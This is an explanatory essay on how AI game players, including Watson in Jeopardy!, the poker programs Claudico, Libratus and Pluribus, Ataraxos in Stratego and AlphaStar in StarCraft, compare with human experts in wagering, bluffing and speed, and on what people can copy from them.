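The losses are ranges because the archive doesn't show how confident the contestants were. Tesauro and colleagues therefore made one estimate that should be too low and another that should be too high.

For the low estimate, the researchers kept each contestant's actual right or wrong answer, replaced the contestant's bet with the program's, and simulated the rest of the game from the new score. The program's bets gained 2.9 points on average. The program had to assume average accuracy for a clue in that row of the board, which ranged from about 72% for the top two rows to 57% for the bottom one. Contestants knew more about their own chances, so the program would presumably have gained more with the same information.

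The high estimate ignores the actual answers and assumes that each contestant's chance of being right equaled the average accuracy. This method counts a small bet as an error even when the contestant had good reason to doubt their answer. It gave a loss of 4.0 points. Watson's average loss across all Daily Doubles was about 0.25 points, roughly half of which came from its risk controls.

Both estimates rely on the same simulator, so the true figure could lie outside the range if the simulator is inaccurate about how games develop. But betting too little hurt trailing players more than leaders, which agrees with the theory.

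One contestant had $10,400 when the last Daily Double came up, against opponents with $11,400 and $9,400. Eight clues worth a total of $10,800 remained. The contestant had already answered one clue in the category correctly, and the Daily Double was one of the easier ones, so Tesauro and colleagues put the chance of a right answer at 70%. The contestant bet $1,000. With that bet, the chance of winning the game was 39% after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one, or 0.7 × 39 + 0.3 × 31 = 36.6% overall. Betting everything would have made the chance of winning 70% after a right answer and 3% after a wrong one, or 49.9% overall.

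With these figures, betting everything is better than betting $1,000 for anyone with more than about a 47% chance of being right. The average contestant does better than that even on the hardest row of the board, so this contestant didn't need an exact estimate of their accuracy to see that a large bet was better. But a large bet carried a 30% chance of being almost certainly out of the game, and Tesauro and colleagues suspect that this risk puts people off. The contestant answered correctly and still won the game.

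Contestants also seem to base their bets on the clue's printed value. Michael Jetter and Jay Walker analysed 12,596 Daily Double bets and found that more than half were within $500 of that value, although players could have bet up to $5,914 on average. The Jeopardy! Fan's *New Research On Daily Double Bets Quantify Bias* describes the study and cites a recent champion, Lani Gonzalez, who bet $800 on an $800 clue because that "seemed fair if I lost".

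A reader of the site objected that the pattern might have another cause. Jetter and Walker had assumed that a clue's value is unrelated to its difficulty, but in the second round contestants answered 72% of $800 Daily Doubles correctly and only 57% of $2,000 ones. This doesn't explain the pattern, because players should bet less on harder clues, but they bet more. The reader's stronger objection was that most people play the board from top to bottom, so they have more money to bet by the time they reach the high-value clues. Jetter and Walker did adjust for the player's score, which should remove most of this effect.

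### How sure to be before answering

On ordinary clues, players take a risk when they press the buzzer. For most of the game, Watson tried to answer whenever its confidence was above about 50%. Many contestants who played practice games against it were surprised that this threshold was so low, and some objected strongly. At 50% confidence, answering a $1,000 clue adds nothing to a player's score on average, and a wrong answer may help an opponent.

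Their mistake was to compare answering with a clue that nobody answers. If Watson stays silent, an opponent will probably take the money. Suppose a right answer raises a player's win probability by G, a wrong one lowers it by G, and leaving the clue to the opponents changes it by N, which is negative. After a wrong answer the opponents can still try, so the player loses about G and then N as well. With confidence c, answering is better when

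c·G + (1 − c)·(N − G) > N

which simplifies to c > G/(2G − N). For a $1,000 clue early in the game, Tesauro and colleagues estimated G at about 3.25 points and N at about −0.96 points if the players' knowledge is unrelated, which gives a threshold of 44%. A contestant should therefore sometimes answer when more likely to be wrong than right, even though this lowers their chance of winning on average, because silence lowers it further.

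The advice reverses on a rebound, because a clue that an opponent has just missed is probably harder than it looked. Contestants should try only if they were at least about 67% sure before hearing one wrong answer, or about 78% sure before hearing two. In IBM's model, a player who started out 80% sure should be only 50% sure after two opponents have missed.

Contestants can learn these rules in advance, but near the end of a game the right threshold may change completely from one score to the next. The most important breakpoint is what players call a lockout, where the leader has more than twice the second player's score before Final Jeopardy. Tesauro and colleagues calculated Watson's threshold for a $2,000 clue, the last before Final Jeopardy, with the opponents on $13,000 and $6,600. Watson needs more than $26,000 to lock out the second player.

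| Watson's score | Confidence needed to answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just below $13,000 | 12% | A right answer takes the lead, and a wrong one leaves Watson in second place, where it already is |
| Just above $13,000 | 65% | A wrong answer gives up the lead |
| $23,000 | Never answer | Even a right answer gives only $25,000, too little for a lockout |
| $25,000 | Almost none | A right answer secures the lockout, and Watson doesn't have one to lose |
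| $27,000 | Some | A wrong answer loses the lockout, but so does a right answer from the second player |
| $29,000 | Almost none | A wrong answer still leaves $27,000, and a right one stops the second player from scoring |

In one practice game, the confidence Watson needed to buzz in fell to zero. Watson had $28,000, the opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and the last clue was worth $800. The second player could escape the lockout only by answering correctly, whether Watson stayed silent or answered wrongly and fell to $27,200. A right answer from Watson would win the game at once, so it had nothing to lose by guessing, even with no idea of the answer.

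One former champion's game against Watson showed how hard it is for people to judge in time whether buzzing is worth the risk. Watson had $25,200 and the champion had $12,800 when Watson missed the last $2,000 clue and fell to $23,200. The champion could already pass that score by doubling to $25,600 in Final Jeopardy, and a right answer on the same clue would not have improved the champion's chances. But the champion buzzed, got it wrong and fell to $10,800, less than half of Watson's score, so doubling was no longer enough. The arithmetic needed to avoid this error is easy, one subtraction and one doubling, but a player under pressure has only a moment to do it.

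### The odd amounts on television

Watson's bets in the televised match puzzled viewers because many of them were not round numbers. Rashid (2011) reported Daily Double bets of $2,127 and $367 in the second game and a Final Jeopardy bet of $17,973 in *IBM’s Watson ‘Our New Computer Overlord’ in ‘Jeopardy’*. The host, Alex Trebek, said Watson was "capable of some weird wagers".

Watson's Daily Double bets were not always multiples of $100 because, by the time of the broadcast, IBM had made the code fast enough to evaluate other amounts. One reason for using round bets also no longer applied. Round bets made ties for first place more likely, and in ordinary games at the time all the tied players won, but the televised match would have settled such a tie with an extra clue. Some of Watson's bets were still round, such as the $1,000 it bet on its first televised Daily Double, which the fan site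 The Jeopardy! Fan recorded.

The last few digits probably made little difference in most cases, because the win probability usually changes slowly near the best bet. Watson's $6,700 bet, for example, was $2,600 below the optimum but lowered its win probability by only 0.2 points. Tesauro noted that the odd amounts have the small advantage of making the opponents' arithmetic harder.

Watson's $17,973 bet was the largest that still guaranteed it would win the match. Before Final Jeopardy, Watson had $59,174 over the two games. Jennings had $4,800 from the first game and $18,200 from the second, so the most he could reach was $4,800 + 2 × $18,200 = $41,200. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $41,201, one dollar more. The bet therefore carried no risk of losing the match, although Rashid described it as a departure from Watson's usual conservative betting. A human contestant could have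 done the same calculation by hand.

### What people could copy

Strong players began to bet like Watson as soon as they had to play against it. IBM expected the former champions in the second series of practice games to realise that they needed very large Daily Double bets, and its simulated champions bet nearly everything unless they were close to certain of winning. The real champions also bet this way, so people could do so even under studio conditions when they thought the situation required it.

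Ordinary contestants have moved in the same direction more slowly. J! Archive, a fan-maintained database, lists every recorded bet. The table draws on its *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Season 25* (2008–09), before Watson appeared, and its pages for Season 35 (2018–19), when James Holzhauer played, Season 41 (2024–25), and *Jeopardy! Masters*, the special tournament for top players.

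| Second-round Daily Doubles | Average bet | Players who bet everything | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | $2,743 | 15 of 457 | 64% |
| 2018–19 | $4,148 | 54 of 456 | 74% |
| 2024–25 | $3,685 | 98 of 460 | 63% |
| *Jeopardy! Masters* | $6,904 | 76 of 112 | 81% |

Contestants in 2024–25 bet a third more on average than those in 2008–09 and were over six times as likely to bet everything. They answered no more accurately, so contestants must have changed their strategy or become more willing to take risks. The rise has not been steady. The average bet on the first Daily Double of the second round fell from $4,292 in 2023–24, according to J! Archive's page for Season 40, to $3,534 a year later. The top players in *Jeopardy! Masters* bet far more than anyone else, but they are also right more often, so larger bets are correct for them.

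How much of the change is due to Watson is unclear. The average bet in 2019 was only about $200 higher than in 2001, according to an analysis reported in Uproxx's *‘Jeopardy!’ Champ James Holzhauer’s Daily Double Dominance Is The Evolution Of Recent Strategy*, so contestants had not rushed to copy Watson. Many people in the game give more credit to Holzhauer, a professional sports gambler who won more than $2.4 million that year. He looked for the most valuable clues first and made Daily Double bets nearly four times the average, according to The Conversation's *Can James Holzhauer be stopped?*. Jennings prepared for a later tournament by watching recordings of Holzhauer, according to Cheat Sheet's *Jeopardy GOAT Ken Jennings Says James Holzhauer Changed Game*.

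In an interview that the Las Vegas Sun (2019) reprinted, Holzhauer called traditional play too risk-averse and said that his own strategy "actually minimizes the risk of me losing a game". His largest bets, two of $25,000, support this claim. He made one when he had $46,800 and his nearest rival had $7,000, and the other when he had $44,114 and his nearest rival had $3,800. Both times, a wrong answer would still have left him with more than double that rival's score.

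Those bets hardly affected Holzhauer's chance of winning, but they raised his prize, since the winner keeps the money. Watson's formula counted only the chance of winning, not the size of the prize. Some of Holzhauer's other bets were real gambles. He bet $11,914 of his $12,400 while trailing by $2,000, and he once bet all of his $14,600 on the third clue of the second round.

Some contestants know the right bet and still avoid it. Matt Amodio, another long-running champion, called a big wager "mathematically the right thing to do, and I just hate it" in Cheat Sheet's *Why Jeopardy Champ Matt Amodio Isn't a Fan of This James Holzhauer Strategy*. The Conversation's article is by a former champion who was cautious in his first five games and later bet the maximum on four of five Daily Doubles in tournaments. He advises contestants to train themselves out of everyday risk aversion before appearing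 on the show.

Holzhauer gave a better reason for holding back. Players who bet more than they are comfortable with may start to tremble and then answer badly. Watson's formula assumes that the size of the bet does not affect the chance of a right answer, but for a nervous person that chance may fall as the bet rises. For the contestant with $10,400, betting everything is better than betting $1,000 at the full 70% accuracy unless nerves reduce the chance of a right answer on the larger bet to about 50%. That seems a large drop, but in many positions the big bet has a smaller advantage, so a smaller drop would cancel it.

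People can also get close to the best bet without a computer. In Board Control's *How to Evaluate Daily Double Wagering*, a former champion reviews a Daily Double he or she played when the scores were $12,000, $7,000 and $2,800. With perhaps five seconds to decide between $4,000 and $6,000, the author bet $4,000. A win-probability model later showed that the best bet was $3,500, assuming average accuracy for the clue, but $4,000 was only 0.04 points worse. The author warns that such models are "sledgehammers, not scalpels", and uses them to look for big mistakes.

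One such mistake was a $10,000 bet by Prasad Patil, a contestant who had $14,800 and was behind with eight clues left. A right answer would put him ahead by only $600, compared with $5,400 if he bet everything. A wrong answer would leave him with almost no chance either way, so the $4,800 he kept in reserve was worth very little. At an estimated 60% chance of a right answer, his bet raised his win probability by about 24 percentage points, and betting everything would have raised it by about 35. The contestant with $10,400 faced a similar choice, and both could have followed the rule that there is little point in holding money back once a wrong answer would all but end the game.

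IBM's simulations suggest that much of the benefit in other parts of the game also comes from simple rules. Against models of the strongest human players, Watson won 62% of simulated matches when it took clues in order from the top left of the board. It won 69% when it looked for Daily Doubles in the rows where they usually appear, which a person can also do. Recalculating each square's probability of hiding one after every clue, which is beyond a person, added only 2 more points.

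The results for Final Jeopardy are similar. Tesauro and colleagues found that a short list of rules, which a contestant could memorise in an evening, reproduced most of Watson's calculated bets. When they replaced contestants' bets in 2,092 old games with those the rules recommended, the second-placed player's win rate rose from 28.2% to 34.4%. The full calculation did no better for that player. These gains may be somewhat smaller against new opponents, because Watson's model of human betting came from the same archive of games.

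People cannot find the unusual cases during play. In one practice game Watson had $19,800, its opponents had $14,300 and $13,000, and four clues worth a total of $2,400 remained after the Daily Double. Watson's win probability had a peak at a bet of about $3,000, which protected the lead. It began to climb steeply at $6,400, because winning that bet and all four remaining clues would give Watson exactly twice the nearest opponent's score, and it kept rising until about $12,000. A contestant who chose a bet midway between $3,000 and $12,000 could have done worse than one who chose either amount.

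A $100 difference in a bet can change a player's chance of winning. For example, a player with $5,000 might find the last Daily Double when the opponents have $21,400 and $2,800 and five clues worth $6,000 in total remain. Betting everything gives a 6.4% chance of winning, and betting $4,900 gives 7.2%. The player's best hope is to enter Final Jeopardy with exactly half of the leader's score, because the leader can then guarantee a win by betting nothing, and the player can tie by betting everything and answering correctly. The leader's $21,400 is an odd multiple of $200, and the remaining clues are all worth multiples of $400, so half of the leader's score going into Final Jeopardy will be an odd multiple of $100. The player can still reach such a score after betting $4,900, which leaves $9,900 or $100, but not after betting $5,000, which leaves $10,000 or nothing. A contestant can learn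 this trick now that a program has found it, but would still have to recognise the position in the few seconds allowed for a bet.

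## Poker matches against professionals

Watson could bet whatever its formula favoured without revealing much, but a bet in poker gives opponents information about the bettor's cards. Opponents learn to fold if a player bets heavily only with strong hands, and learn when to call if the player's bluffs follow a regular pattern. Good players therefore mix their actions at set frequencies, which makes poker a better test of exact randomisation than a quiz show.

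The matches in this section used no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, which the dealer turns up in three stages. Players bet in four rounds, one before the public cards and one after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Each hand counted separately in these matches, and every chip was worth the same. The best strategy was the one with the highest average winnings, so a player had no reason to play more safely when ahead or gamble when behind.

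### How often to bluff

Suppose all the cards are out and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor bets b times the pot, so the opponent must risk b to win 1 + b. If a share x of such bets are bluffs, a call gains on average

x(1 + b) − (1 − x)b

This is zero when x = b/(1 + 2b). If the bettor bluffs less often than that, the opponent should always fold, and the strong hands win nothing extra. If the bettor bluffs more often, the opponent should always call.

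The opponent also has to mix calls and folds. If the pot is 1 and the bet is b, a bluff wins 1 when the opponent folds and loses b when they call. Against an opponent who calls with a share c of their hands, a bluff gains (1 − c) − c·b on average, which is zero when c = 1/(1 + b). Calling less often than this makes every bluff profitable, while calling more often loses too much to strong hands.

| Size of bet | Share of bets that should be bluffs | Share of hands the opponent should call with | Bettor's average winnings if half their hands are unbeatable | Opponent's gain per call if the bluffing share is 2 points too high |
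|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 75% of the pot | 0.06 pots |
| 3 times the pot | 43% | 25% | 88% of the pot | 0.14 pots |
| 10 times the pot | 48% | 9% | 95% of the pot | 0.42 pots |

With no betting, the bettor would win half the pot on average. Larger bets are better because they win more when the opponent calls a strong hand and let the bettor bluff with more of the worthless hands. With a bet of ten times the pot, the bettor should bluff with ten of every eleven worthless hands. Ganzfried (2015) describes the same game in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* and notes that the best bet is always the player's whole stack, even if that means betting 1,000,000 to win a pot of 1.

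But a huge bet is harder to balance. The same small error in bluffing frequency costs seven times as much when the bet is ten times the pot as when it equals the pot. A player can randomize by glancing at the second hand of a clock, but still has to know the right frequency for each hand in each situation.

The opponent has trouble too, because the bettor's cards stay hidden unless the opponent calls. Detecting a bluffing share that was 2 percentage points too high would take about 2,500 called bets. An opponent who called one huge bet in eleven would have to face more than 27,000 huge bets to call that many. A person whose bluffing share is slightly off could therefore go undetected for a long time.

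In a real hand, the bettor seldom knows who is ahead, and a huge bet is expensive when the opponent has the better hand. A program has to calculate both when to make such a bet and how often.

### Three matches

Claudico, a program Ganzfried helped create at Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at a Pittsburgh casino in 2015. Its successor, Libratus, played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus beat each of them individually. Both matches were heads-up, meaning only two players took part in each hand.

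Pluribus played the six-player game in 2019. In one experiment, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against one copy of the program. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

The usual measure of success is thousandths of a big blind won per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start the pot.

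| Match | Hands | Program's average result, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Statistical certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −92 | Significant at the 90% level but not at 95% |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals, 2019 | 10,000 | +48, with a standard error of 25 | p = 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | +33, with a standard error of 15 | p = 0.014 |

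The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program were no better than its opponents. Libratus's p-value assumes that the hands were independent. Both sides changed their play during the match, but Libratus's margin was so large that this hardly matters.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether the program was better than the professionals. A two-sided test, which also allows for it being worse, would give a p-value of about 0.056 for the match against five professionals, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The match with five copies of Pluribus would still be significant, at about 0.03.

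None of the professionals could lose their own money. Each player received at least $10,000 from a prize pool in the Claudico match and at least $20,000 in the Libratus match. Those who faced a single copy of Pluribus received between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. They may all have played more boldly than they would have with their own money at stake.

### How researchers reduced the luck

Luck has a large effect on the results of no-limit poker. To reduce this effect, the organisers of the Claudico match had pairs of professionals play mirrored hands. One professional played against Claudico in one room while a partner in another room played the same deal with the cards reversed. After two weeks of play, there was still some doubt about whether Claudico or the professionals were better.

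In Ganzfried's example, one professional wins $5,000 with a pair of aces against the program's kings, which looks like good play. But in the mirrored hand, the program wins $10,000 with the aces against the professional's partner, who has the kings, so the program comes out $5,000 ahead over the two hands. Mirroring removes much of the luck of the deal, but a random decision to bluff can still turn out well in one room and badly in the other.

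For Pluribus, the researchers used AIVAT, a method that estimates how lucky each random event was and subtracts that luck from the score. Suppose the program bluffs half the time in some situation and checks (declines to bet) the other half. A rough estimate values the bluff at 200 chips and the check at 100, an average of 150. If the program bluffs and wins 500, AIVAT records 500 − 200 + 150 = 450, because bluffing was worth about 50 more than average.

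Bad estimates make the method less useful but do not favour either side, because the corrections average out to zero over many hands. Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so the evaluators also averaged over all those hands instead of counting only the one it was dealt.

According to *AIVAT* (2016), the method cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands. The 10,000 hands in each Pluribus experiment gave roughly the same precision as 90,000 hands without it. In the experiment with five copies of Pluribus, the researchers also replayed each hand with another copy in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's.

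AIVAT can correct for the program's random choices because the program's probabilities are recorded. People cannot state the probabilities behind their own choices, so AIVAT could not remove the luck in the professionals' decisions. Brown and Sandholm therefore could not establish how well any single professional had done against the one copy of Pluribus.

### Claudico's strange bets

Claudico played in ways that many professionals would have called mistakes. People typically used a few bet sizes between half the pot and the full pot, but Claudico sometimes bet only a tenth of the pot and sometimes bet all its chips, many times the size of the pot. It also "limped" with nearly 10% of its hands, matching the big blind on its first turn instead of raising. Ganzfried quotes the advice "Limping is for Losers" from a popular strategy book.

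In one hand Claudico bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with very weak cards. A balanced player betting 11 times the pot would be bluffing nearly half the time, so a bluff of that size was not absurd in itself. The mistake was bluffing without a spade. Three of the public cards were spades, so the opponent could have a flush (five cards of one suit), and holding a spade would have made that less likely.

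A spade would have helped because the opponent cannot hold a card that the bluffer has. The opponent should call a bet of this size with only about 8% of hands, so removing even a few strong flushes from that group makes a bluff noticeably safer. Claudico's calculation for the last betting round treated all the weakest hands alike, whether or not they contained a useful spade.

Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, thought this made the huge bets a real weakness. Claudico's team agreed and removed them partway through the match. But Dong Kim, another of the four, told Ganzfried afterwards that the professionals had analysed the huge bets and found that Claudico profited from them. Claudico also seems to have made money from the hands it limped with.

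Polk considered Claudico's biggest weakness to be how it handled bet sizes it had not planned for. The program had worked out its strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes. When an opponent bet a different amount, Claudico treated it as one of the nearby sizes, chosen at random with probabilities set by a formula. For example, a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 might count as no bet at all with probability 1/6 and as a quarter-pot bet with probability 5/6.

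The errors could add up over a hand. In one case Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It folded, although it needed only a 25% chance of winning for a call to be profitable and had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual cards. Polk reviewed the records of this hand and a similar one, and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been as small as the program assumed.

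Claudico could randomise exactly and still lose because it sometimes used the wrong pot size. Its unfamiliar bets didn't show how well it played, since the plays that looked worst may have made money while it lost money on others.

Claudico's developers did not know what to expect from the match because they had tested their programs only against other programs. An earlier version of Claudico had beaten every opponent in the 2014 computer poker competition. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that Hyperborean, another strong program from that year, lost to an opponent designed to find its weaknesses. Hyperborean lost between 721 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets the opponent could use, while a player who folded every hand would lose at most 750.

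### What Libratus and Pluribus did differently

Libratus addressed Claudico's main weakness by calculating a new response to the exact size of an unexpected bet, at least in the later betting rounds. In a small version of poker, this method reduced the program's average loss against the strongest possible opponent from 1.465 big blinds per hand to 0.119.

In the early betting rounds of each hand, Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets to the nearest size it knew. Each night, its developers' software picked out three bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any Libratus had prepared for, and calculated proper responses to them, so the professionals' search for weaknesses helped to fix the program. Libratus also randomly varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% in either direction between hands, so its opponents had to keep adjusting.

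Pluribus considered up to 14 bet sizes in a single situation. It learned by playing against itself, without using any human games, and kept the same strategy throughout the experiments. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players take turns in each position, so a program that follows one doesn't need to read its opponents. This guarantee doesn't hold with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus's strategy works comes from its results.

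Before acting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could hold in that situation, balanced those choices, and then made the choice for the cards it actually held. Elias said its major strength was its use of mixed strategies. AFP's *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) quotes him as saying that people try to do the same, but that most "just can't" do it randomly and consistently.

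Pluribus's most surprising habit was the "donk bet". A player makes a donk bet by calling an opponent's bet and then betting first when the next public card appears, instead of checking as usual and letting the opponent act. Professionals traditionally regard this as weak, but Brown and Sandholm (2019) found that Pluribus did it far more often than professionals do.

Pluribus also confirmed the traditional advice against limping from any seat except the small blind, which has already paid half the big blind. It limped early in its training but gradually stopped doing so from the other seats. This doesn't contradict Claudico's results, because in a two-player game only the small blind can limp.

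### What people can copy

Making a donk bet or an overbet (a bet larger than the pot) takes no special skill. Noam Brown says overbets spread through high-stakes games after Libratus, which suggests that strong players had avoided them out of habit. For donk bets, there is only Brown's prediction, in a Carnegie Mellon University statement, that some of Pluribus's strategies "might even change the way pros play the game".

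Many professionals now study with solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium strategies for situations the user enters. Nobody can memorise the full output, so players have to simplify it, and the bluffing calculation suggests that they lose little by doing so. A bettor who never bets more than three times the pot wins 88% of the pot on average, compared with 95% at ten times the pot, but loses only a third as much from each error in bluffing frequency.

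Leaving out rare actions may also do little harm against some opponents. When Brown and Sandholm removed low-probability actions from the later rounds of Libratus's prepared strategy, its result against an older program went from −8 to +18 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The margins of error were about as large as the change, so the improvement may have been chance. They warn that the simpler strategy is more predictable and easier for an adaptive opponent to exploit. However, Ganzfried cites a program for poker with fixed bet sizes that became harder to exploit after similar rounding.

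Elias's explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how much of Pluribus's advantage came from exact randomisation, because the program also calculated better than its opponents and the experiments did not measure the two separately. Some professionals may also have lost money through caution. Ferguson tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations, but he lost less than Elias (25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 40). Brown and Sandholm suggest that his caution might be the reason, though the difference is well within the range of chance.

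### Stratego

A program called Ataraxos has since achieved a more lopsided result in Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information. Each player arranges 40 pieces, including soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players cannot see the rank of an enemy piece until it fights. There are more than 10^66 possible starting arrangements, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026).

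An earlier program, DeepNash, reached the level of human experts in 2022 without searching ahead during play. Ataraxos also learned by self-play, but it searches before each move by generating likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces and testing its options against them. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training at a few thousand dollars.

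Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Against an equally strong opponent, it would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in only about one series in 3,900. According to the developers' game archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the margin is unprecedented at the highest level. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, explained that results between top players are normally close because they have to take risks.

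Niemeijer also had the advantage of knowing that Ataraxos, unlike a human opponent, would never change its strategy, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that the series lasted three weeks and that Ataraxos won 39 games and lost 2 against leading players at the world championship.

Bluffing in Stratego raises the same problem as in poker. "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it", said Gabriele Farina, one of the developers of the Stratego program Ataraxos, in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). According to Spider's Web, Ataraxos uses some common bluffs less often than people do, but takes other risks that experienced players usually avoid. It also often keeps pieces that people tend to sacrifice early.

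Farina, quoted by Infobae, added that people may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas Ataraxos does not overreact or give away its secrets. Players could train themselves to stay calm then, but it may be harder to learn when they can safely leave the piece in place, because that depends on what the opponent's hidden pieces are likely to be.

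## StarCraft and Dota with the machine's speed limited

Unlike poker or Stratego, real-time video games reward quick reactions and good aim, so researchers can slow a program down to test whether its strategies depend on speed. The best-known tests date from 2017 to 2019, so they show what the methods of that time could achieve under limits, not what is possible now.

### AlphaStar's army

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, and each tries to destroy all the other's buildings. They make strategic decisions, such as when to build a second base and which units to produce, and also control individual units in battle. Unit control rewards speed because a battle can involve dozens of units, each of which can take its own orders. The usual measure of speed is actions (commands) per minute, and professionals average several hundred.

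AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind, learned first by imitating recorded human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reports that the program beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018. Both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. Komincz was among the ten strongest Protoss players, while Wünsch normally played another race. Komincz then won a live game against a modified version, which made AlphaStar's record 10–1.

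AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, an early Protoss unit that shoots from a distance and can jump in and out of battle with an ability called Blink. In the fourth game against Komincz, its Stalkers gradually destroyed all his Immortals, a stronger unit that players expect to defeat Stalkers. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, suggested that building so many Stalkers may be a good choice only for a player with superhuman control.

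AlphaStar also kept building workers past the point where people often stop. This delayed its second base but gave it spare workers if the opponent killed some. The habit required no special speed, so people could copy it if it proved useful.

### How a timely retreat changes the best army

A simplified battle shows why unit control affects which army a player should build. Suppose ten light units fight five heavy ones. Each light unit has 100 health and deals 10 damage per second, and each heavy unit has 300 health and deals 20. Both armies initially deal 100 damage per second, but the heavy army has 1,500 health and the light army only 1,000. Each side shoots at one enemy at a time, and a damaged unit deals full damage until it dies.

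If nobody retreats, the heavy army kills one light unit in each of the first three seconds. Each death reduces the light army's damage by 10 per second, so it takes about 3.4 seconds to kill its first heavy unit, and by then it has only seven units left. It keeps falling further behind, and the heavy army wins with three of its five units alive.

Suppose the player with the light army pulls each unit back just before it dies. The heavy units have to switch to a fresh target, and the damaged unit keeps shooting from behind the others. The light army therefore keeps dealing 100 damage per second and kills a heavy unit every three seconds. The heavy army deals 300 damage in the first three seconds, 240 in the next three, then 180, 120 and 60, for a total of 900. This is less than the light army's total health, so the light army wins in 15 seconds without losing a unit.

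In larger armies of this kind, if nobody retreats, the side with the higher product of total damage per second and total health wins. If one side retreats perfectly, its product effectively doubles. Only units that can escape and still fight benefit, which favours units like Stalkers over slow or short-range ones. The light army is therefore a better choice than the heavy one only for a player who can time the retreats.

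The retreats also have to be quick. If the light units spend more than about a tenth of the fight not shooting, the heavy army survives long enough to deal over 1,000 damage, and light units start to die. The player doesn't need to give many orders, since nine retreats in 15 seconds, at three actions each, come to only 108 actions per minute. The hard part is choosing the right unit out of ten and moving it in time, because early in the fight a unit under fire survives for only a second. Like the accurate driver passing close to a wall, a player with exact timing can leave a smaller margin and use almost all of a unit's health.

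### How fast AlphaStar played

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, whose keyboard settings inflated his figure. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

However, a low average still allows short, fast bursts. According to Irpan, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to a rate of 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use them all in two seconds, which is a rate of 1,500 per minute. Viewers noticed bursts of 900 and even 1,500. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either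 human player's.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined what the players were doing at their fastest. He compared recordings of AlphaStar's games against Komincz with 15 games between professionals.

| Actions per minute | Professionals | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Average in AlphaStar's second game against Komincz | 270 | 180 |
| Fastest five seconds of that game | 615 | 495 |
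| Usual range for the fastest five seconds of combat | 200–350 | Nearly 500 or more in each win over Komincz |

Komincz reached his top speed early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which probably had little effect on the result. Another leading professional's fastest ten seconds included many repeated commands, which a player can give by holding down a key. AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where most of its actions were separate, precisely timed orders. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of fighting, and no clear case of a person doing so. One professional won a tournament game without exceeding 215 actions per minute in any fight that Korzekwa measured.

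Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. His exact figures are uncertain because he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But the gap is large, and the comparison ignores accuracy, which was probably another advantage for AlphaStar because it sent its orders directly to the game and could not misclick.

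DeepMind supported its conclusion with a different test, in which it trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. This version was almost as strong as one that didn't have to. But the test limited what the program could see, not how fast or accurately it could act. DeepMind also measured strength on an internal leaderboard, where the opponents were other versions of AlphaStar with similar abilities. The result therefore doesn't show that speed was unimportant against people.

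AlphaStar's accuracy also made some human strategies less useful. Komincz said the games had made him realise how much his play relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

### The game AlphaStar lost

In the ten private games, AlphaStar could see everything within range of its units and buildings at once, but the version that lost the live game had to move the camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost when it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages.

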